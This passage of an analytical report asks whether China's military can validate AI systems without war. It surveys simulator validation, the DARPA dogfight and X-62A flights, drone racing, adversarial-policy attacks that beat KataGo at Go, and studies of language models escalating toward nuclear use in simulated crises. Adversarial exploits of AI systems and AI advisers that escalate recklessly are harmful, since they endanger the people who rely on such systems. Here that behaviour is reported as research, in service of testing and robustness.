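The 3,000 simulated trials do not lower the limit for live conditions or combat, because the rule applies only to conditions like those in the trials. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, an assumption that is easily violated. For example, any error in the simulator is common to all 3,000 trials.

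Live testing soon becomes expensive because it takes so many trials. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 live trials without a failure. With one failure in 30 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 15 per cent at the same confidence level. A navy that fires a handful of its best anti-ship missiles each year would need decades to complete 300 trials.

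Simulation can reduce the number of real trials needed, but testers must still run some. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for robot arms in which testers run some trials both with a real robot and in a simulated copy of the same scene. They then use the average gap between the paired results to correct the results of the other simulations. For example, a robot might succeed in 90 per cent of 10,000 simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, it might succeed in 88 per cent of the simulated runs but only 70 per cent of the real ones. The testers would subtract the 18-point gap from 90 per cent and estimate a real success rate of 72 per cent, with a margin of error that accounts for the small number of pairs.

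In the experiments, this saved 20 to 25 per cent of the real trials needed for a given level of precision. That would be useful for an expensive missile, but at least three-quarters of the live trials would remain. In one case, the simulations differed so much from reality that they brought no benefit. The pairs must also come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Trials on a firing range can correct a simulator only for those conditions, so correcting it for combat would require trials in combat.

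More recent work tries to get more out of the simulated trials, though the methods still need real data. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) notes that the growth in simulated data has not made estimates of real performance proportionally more reliable, because real data are still scarce. It explores whether simulators designed to differ from reality could give better estimates than ones designed to match it. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) combines simulated and real experience during training, and notes that simply mixing the two will fail if the simulator is badly wrong.

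### Militaries with war records have the same problem

The United States has fought several wars since 1945, but it too has struggled to validate its models of combat. In *Models, Data, And War* (1980), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for the US Congress, drew on more than 900 technical reports and articles to examine the models that the Pentagon used to plan its forces. At the time, the Pentagon was spending about $250 million a year on quantitative studies.

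GAO distinguished problems with a well-understood mathematical structure from "squishy" ones. Working out what forces NATO needs to defend itself is a squishy problem, because the answer depends partly on how stubbornly troops will fight. Two analysts with the same knowledge could write plausible models that led to opposite conclusions, and nobody could prove either wrong. GAO called the scientific understanding of conventional war "relatively primitive" and recommended research on past battles and field experiments. The Pentagon replied that its existing arrangements were satisfactory.

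A decade later, a workshop of scientists who had built and used military models reached a harsher conclusion. Its write-up, *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991), reported that the Pentagon spent little on collecting evidence about combat, and that military organisations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster. Some detailed models predicted losses far higher than any in history. Models used in major exercises limited Soviet attacks to speeds that Western officers found believable, although Soviet doctrine called for faster ones. When policymakers asked in early 1989 for the smallest force that could hold NATO's front, analysts' estimates ranged from 15 to 45 divisions.

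The 1991 Gulf War allowed a casualty forecast to be compared with the result. According to the Dupuy Institute, an American organisation that studies historical combat data, US News & World Report reported an official estimate in September 1990 of 20,000 to 30,000 American dead and wounded in a war with Iraq, and press accounts indicated that such figures came from Pentagon computer models. The actual number was well under 1,000. The leaked estimate may have assumed a different kind of campaign, but that alone is unlikely to explain an error of more than twentyfold.

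Models of individual weapons had problems too. GAO's *DOD Simulations* examined three simulations and recommended that the agencies managing them look for ways to fix the simulations' limitations, especially in validation. GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented. By then the Army had stopped using two of the three.

### Fitting equations to Kursk and the Ardennes

The most detailed attempts to compare a theory of combat with real battles concern the equations of Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published them during the First World War. They describe how two forces of *x* and *y* soldiers wear each other down. In the usual versions, *a* and *b* are constants that reflect how deadly the fighting is for each side:

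- **Square law:** d*x*/d*t* = −*ay* and d*y*/d*t* = −*bx*. Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it, as with aimed fire.
- **Linear law:** d*x*/d*t* = −*axy* and d*y*/d*t* = −*bxy*. Losses also depend on how many targets there are to hit, as with unaimed fire into an area.
- **Logarithmic law:** d*x*/d*t* = −*ax* and d*y*/d*t* = −*by*. Losses depend only on a side's own size.

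The choice of law greatly affects the predicted result. If 1,000 soldiers fight 600 equally good ones until one side is gone, the larger force wins with 800 survivors under the square law (√(1,000² − 600²)) and 400 under the linear law. Under the logarithmic law, neither side wipes out the other, because both lose the same percentage of their soldiers over any given time and the ratio stays at five to three.

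For decades analysts could not tell which attrition law was right, because most records gave only each side's strength at the start and end of a battle. Researchers later compiled daily figures for two Second World War campaigns, the battle of Kursk in 1943 and the German offensive in the Ardennes in 1944. Studies of the same Ardennes data reached different conclusions. One favoured the linear law, and another favoured a mixture of the linear and logarithmic laws. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted.

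Lucas and Turkes (2004) found in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* that many versions of the equations fit the data about equally well, so which version appears to fit best depends on the details of the analysis. None of the three basic Lanchester laws fits particularly well or consistently does better than the others.

A common measure of fit is *R*², the share of the variation in daily losses that an equation accounts for. A perfect fit scores 1, and guessing the average every day scores 0. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reports that Lucas and Turkes obtained values of around 0.3 for the Ardennes and 0.1 for Kursk, whichever of the three laws they used.

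Better data improved the fit somewhat. Lucas and Dinges (2004), in *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations to the Battle of Kursk*, counted only the troops who were fighting each day. The linear law then scored 0.62, the logarithmic law 0.54 and the square law 0.29. When they also divided the battle into phases, such as attacks on prepared defences and withdrawals, all three laws reached about 0.8. But using the average losses in each phase, without any Lanchester equation, also scored 0.8. Once the kind of fighting was taken into account, the number of troops on each side added almost nothing.

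Pincombe and colleagues looked for a cause in the ammunition records. For most of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was unrelated to the number of German soldiers in action. Lanchester's equations use the number of soldiers as a proxy for the amount of shooting, so one of their basic assumptions was false at Kursk.

These researchers learned from war records that widely used equations were poor, but not which equations to use instead. This limits the PLA's disadvantage, since even militaries with rich records have rarely confirmed a model of a large battle. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) describes a test of one US Army campaign model against the Ardennes data as one of the few real validations ever done. The Army's analysis agency no longer uses that model. The PLA is still at a disadvantage, because a force that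 has fought with its current weapons can at least find out that some of its assumptions about them are false.

Lanchester's equations failed, but they reduce a battle to a few numbers, and a simulation that tracks individual missiles and radars may do better. Davis and Blumenthal found that the outcomes of past battles were unrelated to the raw ratio of forces, but could be explained once analysts adjusted for terrain, preparation and the quality of the troops. Analysts may not know some of those values in advance, so the models are better at explaining a battle afterwards than at predicting it.

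### What peacetime can test

Bigelow and Davis (2003) write in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models* that validation is fairly straightforward when a model rests on settled theory and reliable data. Models of military tasks vary widely in how well they meet those conditions.

Navigation, maintenance and much of target recognition are the easiest to test because testers can learn the right answers in peacetime, such as a ship's true position, whether an engine part broke, or which vehicle was in a photograph. Hodges gives the example of formulas, based on sound evidence, that predict an aircraft's range from its fuel capacity and design.

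The underlying model doesn't have to be realistic if testers can judge the results directly. Hodges describes DRIVE, a RAND program that scheduled repairs for the US Air Force using a model of part failures that decades of data had contradicted. Early results from a trial at a repair depot suggested that it still scheduled repairs as intended. The PLA could validate a similar AI in its own depots without combat data, though the PLA would still need to allow for battle damage. A target-recognition system would need tests against camouflage and decoys built by people trying hard to fool it.

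A single engagement, such as a missile attack on a ship or a fight between two aircraft, is harder to validate. The physics is testable, and developers have already tried AI in real dogfights and drone races. But *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) explains that data from real aircraft are scarce, expensive and often classified, so developers depend on simulators, and the simulator's accuracy determines how much of what the AI learned still works in a real aircraft.

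The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) told weapons testers not to approve a simulation until they had rigorously compared its predictions with live data, if possible. DOT&E's *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation* (2016) calls it "extremely dangerous" to extend the results to conditions with significantly different physics, timing or threats. Later DOT&E guidance requires a programme's test plan to state the range of conditions the validation will cover, how testers will collect live data for direct comparison and how much statistical risk remains. The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), which replaced several earlier memos.

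AI can help testers make these comparisons. *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (2026) suggests using algorithms to find anomalies in a simulation's output, for example by treating a run as a video and looking for odd patterns. Testers could use such tools to decide where to look, but they would still need live data to know whether an anomaly was an error.

The PLA could do all of this without a war, by comparing the results of its own missile trials with the simulator's predictions and correcting the simulator. It could not test against an enemy's secret wartime jamming, or see how a foreign crew behaves when it expects to die. Validating a simulation of a single engagement is therefore harder without a war, but it is possible over a stated range of conditions. The cost would be considerable, and some uncertainty about the enemy would remain, though good intelligence can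 reduce it.

The outcome of a campaign against a thinking enemy depends on decisions by two governments and thousands of officers, who watch each other and change their methods. No peacetime trial reproduces that, so it is impossible to measure in peacetime how often an AI's campaign plans would succeed in war. A war would not settle the question either. After one successful campaign, the exact version of the rule of three would still put the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent, and the next enemy would have studied that campaign. This part of the problem is the same for the United States as for China.

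The PLA can still test parts of a campaign model without a war. It can measure how fast its ports load ships, how many flights a squadron can sustain and how much fuel a brigade uses, and a campaign plan based on wrong figures for these will fail whatever the enemy does.

A simulator that nobody can validate is still useful for rejecting bad ideas. Hodges reports that a RAND researcher defended the JANUS combat simulation this way. In JANUS, new weapons work as advertised and nothing goes wrong by accident, so they should perform worse in real combat. A weapon that does badly in JANUS is therefore unlikely to do well in a war, but doing well there is not enough to justify adopting it. The PLA could apply the same rule to an AI commander, provided that its simulator really is easier than war. It could then rule out as an adviser any AI that loses to a mediocre blue force in the simulator,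 and put those that win through harder tests.

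## How simulation-trained systems have performed outside simulation

Several AI systems trained mainly in simulators have flown real aircraft, and some have beaten human experts. They have done best where physics largely decides the result and developers could run some real trials to correct the simulator. Few have faced an opponent who was free to study them for weaknesses, as an enemy would in a war.

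### From a simulated dogfight to a real F-16

In August 2020 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI programs flying simulated F-16s. In the final match, a program from Heron Systems, a Maryland contractor, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the event. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) identifies the pilot, call sign "Banger", as an Air Force instructor.

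If the two sides were equally good, the program would win by that score about 3 per cent of the time, so it was probably better than Banger at this game. But the contest covered only one-on-one fights within visual range, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper on a rival entry. DARPA started there because pilots have to master basic manoeuvres before they can escort other aircraft or attack air defences.

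The weapons were also unrealistic. Fortune (2020) reported that each aircraft carried what was essentially a laser beam instead of a gun. A beam hits instantly, but cannon shells take time to reach a target that may be turning away, so a program trained with the beam could learn to take shots that would miss in a real fight. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the DARPA programme, said that pilots never trust "simulation and modeling alone".

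DARPA then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that an AI program can fly. In December 2022, less than three years after the programs began with simulated dogfights, developers loaded their software into the aircraft and flew it several times over a few days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DefenseScoop (2024) counts 21 test flights up to September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a real F-16. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place.

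That is nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The number of lines is a crude measure of how wrong the simulator was, since a new feature can add thousands of lines and a serious error may take one line to fix. But the software clearly wasn't finished when it left the simulator. Engineers could fly a program, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours. Fortune (2024) reported that they also put the data back into the simulator for further training. The chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that until you fly, "it's all guesswork", and an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called it critical to fly the programs to measure the difference between simulated and live flight.

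Edwards presents the dogfights as proof that this kind of AI can fly them safely, which is a weaker claim than saying it can win them. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a US Air Force test pilot, lists what the X-62A still lacked: real-world sensors, a contested environment, uncooperative opponents and any mission other than air-to-air combat. For example, the AI did not have to find its opponent with a radar that the opponent was trying to jam.

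*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software, tested on the X-62A, that keeps the aircraft within safety limits whatever commands it receives. In September 2024 the software passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. If each test point counts as an independent trial, 14 passes still allow a failure rate of up to about 19 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Even so, peacetime flights are a good way to test such software, because an aircraft's limits are much the same in war. The software can stop an AI from crashing the aircraft, but it doesn't improve the AI's tactics.

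A Lockheed Martin AI has also flown missile-evasion tests in the X-62A. According to BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*, students at the Air Force's test pilot school helped define the threat. These flights tested the AI in a real aircraft, but against missiles whose behaviour the testers had chosen.

Research on team combat is less advanced. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* notes that in research on larger formations, each simulated aircraft is still rewarded individually, so an aircraft's reward contains no information about its allies.

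### China's trial with small drones

A month after the US military announced the first X-62A flights, Chinese military researchers reported their own live-flight trial. Two small fixed-wing drones fought each other, one flown by an onboard AI and the other flown remotely by a person on the ground, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*.

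The human pilot moved first, but the AI anticipated the manoeuvre and stayed close behind. The human then tried to lure the AI into flying into the ground, but the AI moved to an ambush position and waited. The Defense Post's *China Claims AI-Controlled Drone Outsmarted Human-Operated UAV* adds that the team, led by Huang Juntao of a PLA research institute, stopped the fight after 90 seconds because the human could not shake off the AI.

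This is useful evidence that the AI could control a real aircraft in gusts and with imperfect sensors, but weak evidence that it was the better pilot. Either of two equally good pilots would win a single fight half the time, and a pilot on the ground cannot feel the aircraft's accelerations. Small drones also fly very differently from a J-20, but they are cheap enough to crash, which is a great advantage for a military that needs real trials.

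An earlier Chinese project used the more common approach. The South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre simulated combat between a drone and a jet fighter, and said their program learned thousands of times faster than comparable American technology. Faster learning saves computing time but does not make the simulator more accurate.

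The drone fight had already taken Chinese AI outside a simulator when Fortune reported in 2024 that there was no indication China had found a way to test it there. Fortune's claim may still hold for full-size fighters. A later South China Morning Post article agreed that the United States was ahead, since its test pilots had taken dogfighting AI into the air while China was still flying drones against each other. The same article described Chinese work on explaining an air-combat program's decisions. Once a manoeuvre has been flown, such explanations could help engineers find out why it failed.

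### Racing drones

Drone racing provides more detailed evidence than air combat because researchers publish their methods and race times determine the winner. Pilots steer small four-rotor drones through a series of gates using video from an onboard camera. The best drones exceed 100 kilometres an hour, and small errors cause crashes.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first autonomous drone to race at the level of human champions. Swift estimates its position from its camera and motion sensors, and a small neural network turns that estimate into commands. The network learned by trial and error over 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

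The team then corrected the simulator in four steps:

1. They flew the drone around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while a motion-capture system recorded its exact position.
2. They compared the recordings with the drone's own position estimates and with the simulator's predictions of how it would move.
3. They built models of the errors and added them to the simulator.
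4. They trained the network for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

A second round of corrections made almost no further difference. To see how much the corrections mattered, the team tested three other controllers in simulation. All three completed the course under ideal conditions, but none finished a lap when the team added realistic aerodynamics or realistic errors in the position estimates.

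Swift raced three champion pilots, each of whom had practised for a week on the seven-gate track. It won 15 of 25 races: 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. An equally matched drone would win at least 15 about 21 per cent of the time, so these results show that Swift was competitive with the champions but don't establish that it was better. Swift set the fastest race time, by half a second. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, though its camera took only a quarter as many pictures per second as theirs.

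Swift needed more real data than the 50 seconds of flight used to correct its simulator. The team had already fitted the simulator's models of drag, the battery and the motor controls to flight records. The corrections also came from the same drone on the same track where it would race, an advantage that the developers of a strike aircraft would not have.

In April 2025 a team from TU Delft, a Dutch university, won a race in Abu Dhabi with an autonomous drone, under less favourable conditions than Swift had. The organisers supplied the drones, designed the track and banned external positioning systems, whereas Swift had raced in what TU Delft calls a flight lab environment. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team trained its networks on many different simulated drones, varying most physical properties by 40 or 50 per cent, instead of correcting the simulator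 from motion-capture data. During the fastest lap, some measured forces went outside the 30 per cent range used in the team's tests, but the drone remained stable.

The team still needed real flights at the venue. A crash or repair could shift the drone's flexible camera mount, so afterwards they flew the drone around the track using a slower, safer network. Because they knew the size and shape of the gates, they could work out the camera's new angle from its pictures of them.

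The Delft drone beat three former world champions in a knockout tournament. It finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, while its human opponents failed to finish. Neither drone finished the final. The fastest time in the third-place heat between two human pilots was 19.14 seconds, so the AI was considerably faster when it finished. Two other teams' AI drones failed to finish their heats against people.

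Simulation predicted the Delft drone's lap times well but its crashes less reliably, because it did not accurately model the errors in estimating position from camera images. A military that trusted the same kind of simulator might predict quite accurately how fast its drones would reach a target but have little idea how many would get there. Unexpected crashes matter more in war than in racing, where a team can repair the drone and try again.

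In October 2026, DeGeurin's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* also credited the Delft drone with a world record. But a human pilot, Minchan Kim of South Korea, beat an AI drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five heats to four in January 2026. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, writes that the AI drone hit a gate in the deciding heat and could not recover. The same institute had built the fastest autonomous drone at the event, according to City AM's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026).

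Other aircraft have repeatedly caused these systems trouble in races, even though none of the opponents was trying to make the AI crash. Swift could not perceive its opponent, and of its ten losses, four came from collisions with the other drone, four from hitting gates and two from being slower. The Delft drone came third in a 2025 race between four AI drones because it had no way to avoid collisions. When four AI drones raced together in January 2026, two hit gates almost immediately, one flew off course and only one finished. A researcher from the institute told Dajani that air disturbed by a nearby drone can affect the sensors and make an AI lose control, and that teams sometimes discover such problems only after a real flight.

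### Deliberately odd play against Go programs

A Go program trains and competes under the same rules, so researchers can study a hostile opponent without any difference between simulation and reality. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly through self-play, is far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

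The researchers' program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query that copy for its move in any position. It first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained their program again. This time it learned what is now known as the cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

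Giving KataGo more computation per move helped surprisingly little. When it examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to play much better than the best humans, it lost 97 per cent of its games to the attacking program. With ten million positions, which can take more than an hour per move, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet amateurs can beat the attacking program, because it plays ordinary Go badly.

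A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from the game records and used it, without help from a computer, to win more than 90 per cent of online games against a highly ranked KataGo program. The expert won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. Tseng, McLean and colleagues note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that the attack also works against other leading programs, including the Chinese programs FineArt and Golaxy.

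Developers can stop a particular attack with a fairly small change to training. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its practice games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The original attacking program then lost all 50 games against one updated version. But after further training, the attacking program won 47 per cent of its games against that same version, even when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move.

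Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The table shows how often the attackers won when the defending program examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from known attack positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of training attackers and defenders | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% |

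The alternating rounds gave some protection. Another attacker, which Tseng and colleagues trained separately, beat the final defender in 81 per cent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining two designs significantly reduced the success rate of the original cyclic attack, which had averaged about 70 per cent. Tseng and colleagues describe that network as more robust but still vulnerable. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still cited the attacks on KataGo as a known weakness of programs in the AlphaZero tradition.

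Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause, because it gives a program only one kind of opponent. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, among other methods.

These results weaken the AlphaZero argument even in a game with known rules, where it should be strongest. KataGo had the correct rules, played an enormous number of games and surpassed every human, but it still had a weakness that a person could learn to exploit. A wargame program might also have learned from wrong rules. Beating every PLA officer in simulation would give it little protection in war against an enemy who looked for tactics none of them had tried.

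The comparison is limited because Wang and colleagues could play as many games as they liked against a copy of their target, whereas an enemy would probably not have a copy of the PLA's program and could not replay a failed attack. Secrecy would therefore offer some protection, but not complete protection, since the cyclic program won 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs it had never trained against.

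The PLA could also attack its own programs before an enemy did. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, KataGo's users had played with it for years without exploiting these weaknesses. Ordinary exercises against officers might miss similar weaknesses in a military program, so testers would need to train other programs specifically to beat it. They could do this in peacetime but would find only the tricks that work in the simulator.

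### Language models in simulated crises

Drone racers could correct their simulator with a minute of flying, but nobody can stage real nuclear crises to correct a program that advises national leaders. Language models, which learn mainly from text, already play such leaders in wargames. The models' advice has practical relevance for the PLA, which has sought software to help commanders plan responses to major events.

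*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) put language models in charge of simulated countries. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), five models played through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a war. All were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to using nuclear weapons, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Their decisions followed no predictable pattern.

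Researchers can better judge how language models behave in a wargame if they know what people would do in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared the responses of 214 national security experts, who played in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with language models' simulations of those teams. The models and the experts agreed considerably at a general level but differed significantly in individual actions and strategic tendencies. The models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their answers.

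A model can agree with a team on most decisions and still differ dangerously on one. If they made the same choice on 19 of 20 questions, they would agree 95 per cent of the time, even if on the last question the team sent a warning and the model ordered a strike that could start a war.

Newer models reason more elaborately about a crisis but have not become reliably cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Their play supported several established theories about commitment, escalation and misperception. The taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop them from escalating, although full strategic attacks were rare. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Under pressure the models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never accommodated the opponent or withdrew.

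These findings don't establish how the same models would behave as advisers to a real government. Newer models have replaced these three, and an adviser usually answers a commander's questions instead of controlling a country. The study also had the models play against each other, so one model's aggression could provoke another's. A human leader might respond with more or less restraint.

Matching human players would not validate a model either. Experts in a wargame know that nobody will die, that their careers are safe and that the game will soon end. They may also misjudge how a foreign government would react, and a model that copied them would repeat the mistake. If a model disagrees with the experts, the difference may reflect something they missed. Using human choices as the standard therefore measures how much the model and the experts disagree, but not which is right.

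Past crises provide real outcomes, but they are few, and the famous ones are in language models' training data. A model that recommends a naval blockade during the Cuban missile crisis may be repeating what President Kennedy did in 1962. Researchers could use obscure or newly declassified crises instead, but the records would show only what followed from the choice that leaders made. Nobody could check what would have happened if those leaders had followed the model's recommendation.

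## Whether inexperienced commanders trust machines too much or too little

A commander who gets advice from a program during a battle has to decide quickly how much to rely on it. Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine too much, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

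A lack of combat experience could lead officers to trust machines too much or too little. Officers who have never seen a battle may defer to a machine because they have no judgement of their own to check it against. Or they may refuse to use it because nobody they respect has seen it work in a war, which would fit with Chinese experts' distrust of opaque systems.

Deferring to a machine is sometimes the right choice. An officer might have to decide whether a radar contact is a missile launcher or a decoy, with a second opinion from a program that is right 80 per cent of the time and whose errors are independent of the officer's. If the officer alone is right 60 per cent of the time, the program is right in about 73 per cent of their disagreements (0.32 ÷ 0.44), so the officer should usually follow it. If the officer is right 90 per cent of the time, the program is right in only about 31 per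 cent of them (0.08 ÷ 0.26), and the officer should usually overrule it. Officers therefore need to know how accurate both they and the program are, and an army without a recent war has little evidence of either under combat conditions.

### Experiments with AI advisers

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including 1,000 city-dwellers in China, used this kind of advice. Participants decided from an aircraft's features whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They first did five practice rounds and learned after each whether they were right. Then they did ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. After most answers, an adviser gave an identification that was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer. The instructions described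 the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants who got no practice questions right changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score. The least skilled changed their answers about equally often whether or not the AI had finished testing. The most skilled did so about 20 per cent of the time for a well-tested AI and 16 per cent for one still in testing. This supports the idea that less skilled people rely more on a machine, and suggests that they pay less attention to whether it has finished testing.

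But these participants knew from the practice rounds how badly they had done. An officer who has won every scripted exercise may be just as unskilled but much more confident, and so less willing to take advice.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in experience of AI, which they measured with questions about participants' knowledge, familiarity and use. They estimated that people with the least AI background changed their answers 20 per cent of the time. The figure peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that people become more likely to follow AI when they know a little about it, but less likely when they know a lot. These questions don't measure combat experience. Officers who have never fought may have studied AI for years, and veterans may know nothing about it.

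Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. To distinguish mistakes from other changes in a military group, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the earlier experiment's task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from that experiment. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

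How well the adviser had been tested also influenced the cadets more than the civilians. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when it was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the civilians' rates barely differed between the two conditions (11.7 and 11.4 per cent).

This result is the most relevant to the PLA because the cadets were on average under 23 and very few of them can have been in combat. People with no experience of war can evidently handle a machine's advice quite well, at least on a task like this one. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this training probably helped, though they cannot prove it. The cadets also got 77 per cent of practice answers right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The civilians had taken part three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools.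 Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, which would make aversion a far bigger problem than automation bias. These rates are probably much too high, because the paper seems to include trials in which the AI merely agreed with a cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 524 trials with advice, close to the paper's total of 516. If so, a cadet who was already right and kept the answer when the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected good advice.

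The evidence that experts are averse to algorithms is better. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people generally gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from another person. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. If combat veterans behave like these professionals, an army led by veterans might reject good advice that less experienced officers would accept. But forecasters are only a rough stand-in for veterans, and a commander's own plan is the kind of alternative that weakened people's preference for the algorithm.

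### What senior American officers trust

In October 2023, Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) surveyed much more senior people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges who were mostly aged 36 to 55. They read about AI systems that the US Army might use in a large war against an equally strong opponent, with nine features varied at random, and rated their trust in each system. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

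Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology in the belief that it will perform reliably. But civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust by 0.31 at their highest level. A perfectly reliable system can still kill many civilians, so the officers were probably also rating what they found acceptable. They were also told how precise each system was. A PLA commander would need someone to have measured that under conditions close enough to war.

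One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that it would be a big part of the future. An earlier article, Lushenko's *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), warns that officers may approve systems they do not trust. Trust ratings like these are therefore a poor guide to what officers would do under orders.

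These officers had decades of service, but the survey compares kinds of AI and does not compare officers with and without combat experience. According to research that Lushenko cites, senior British officers weigh largely the same factors. This is limited evidence about the effect of combat experience, because Britain and the United States fought together in Iraq and Afghanistan. Researchers have also surveyed Australian and Korean soldiers, but Brookings' *Trust but verify*, Lushenko's summary of his own work, calls those studies more descriptive than experimental.

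Lushenko raises one mechanism that matters for the PLA, which is that people sometimes trust an AI because they have watched others use it. In a military, leaders set the norms. Officers waiting for someone they respect to vouch for a system could rely on a veteran who has used it in battle. The PLA has no such veterans, so its officers would have to rely on an enthusiastic superior who knows no more about the system than they do.

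### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how the Army came to trust the automatic mode too much.

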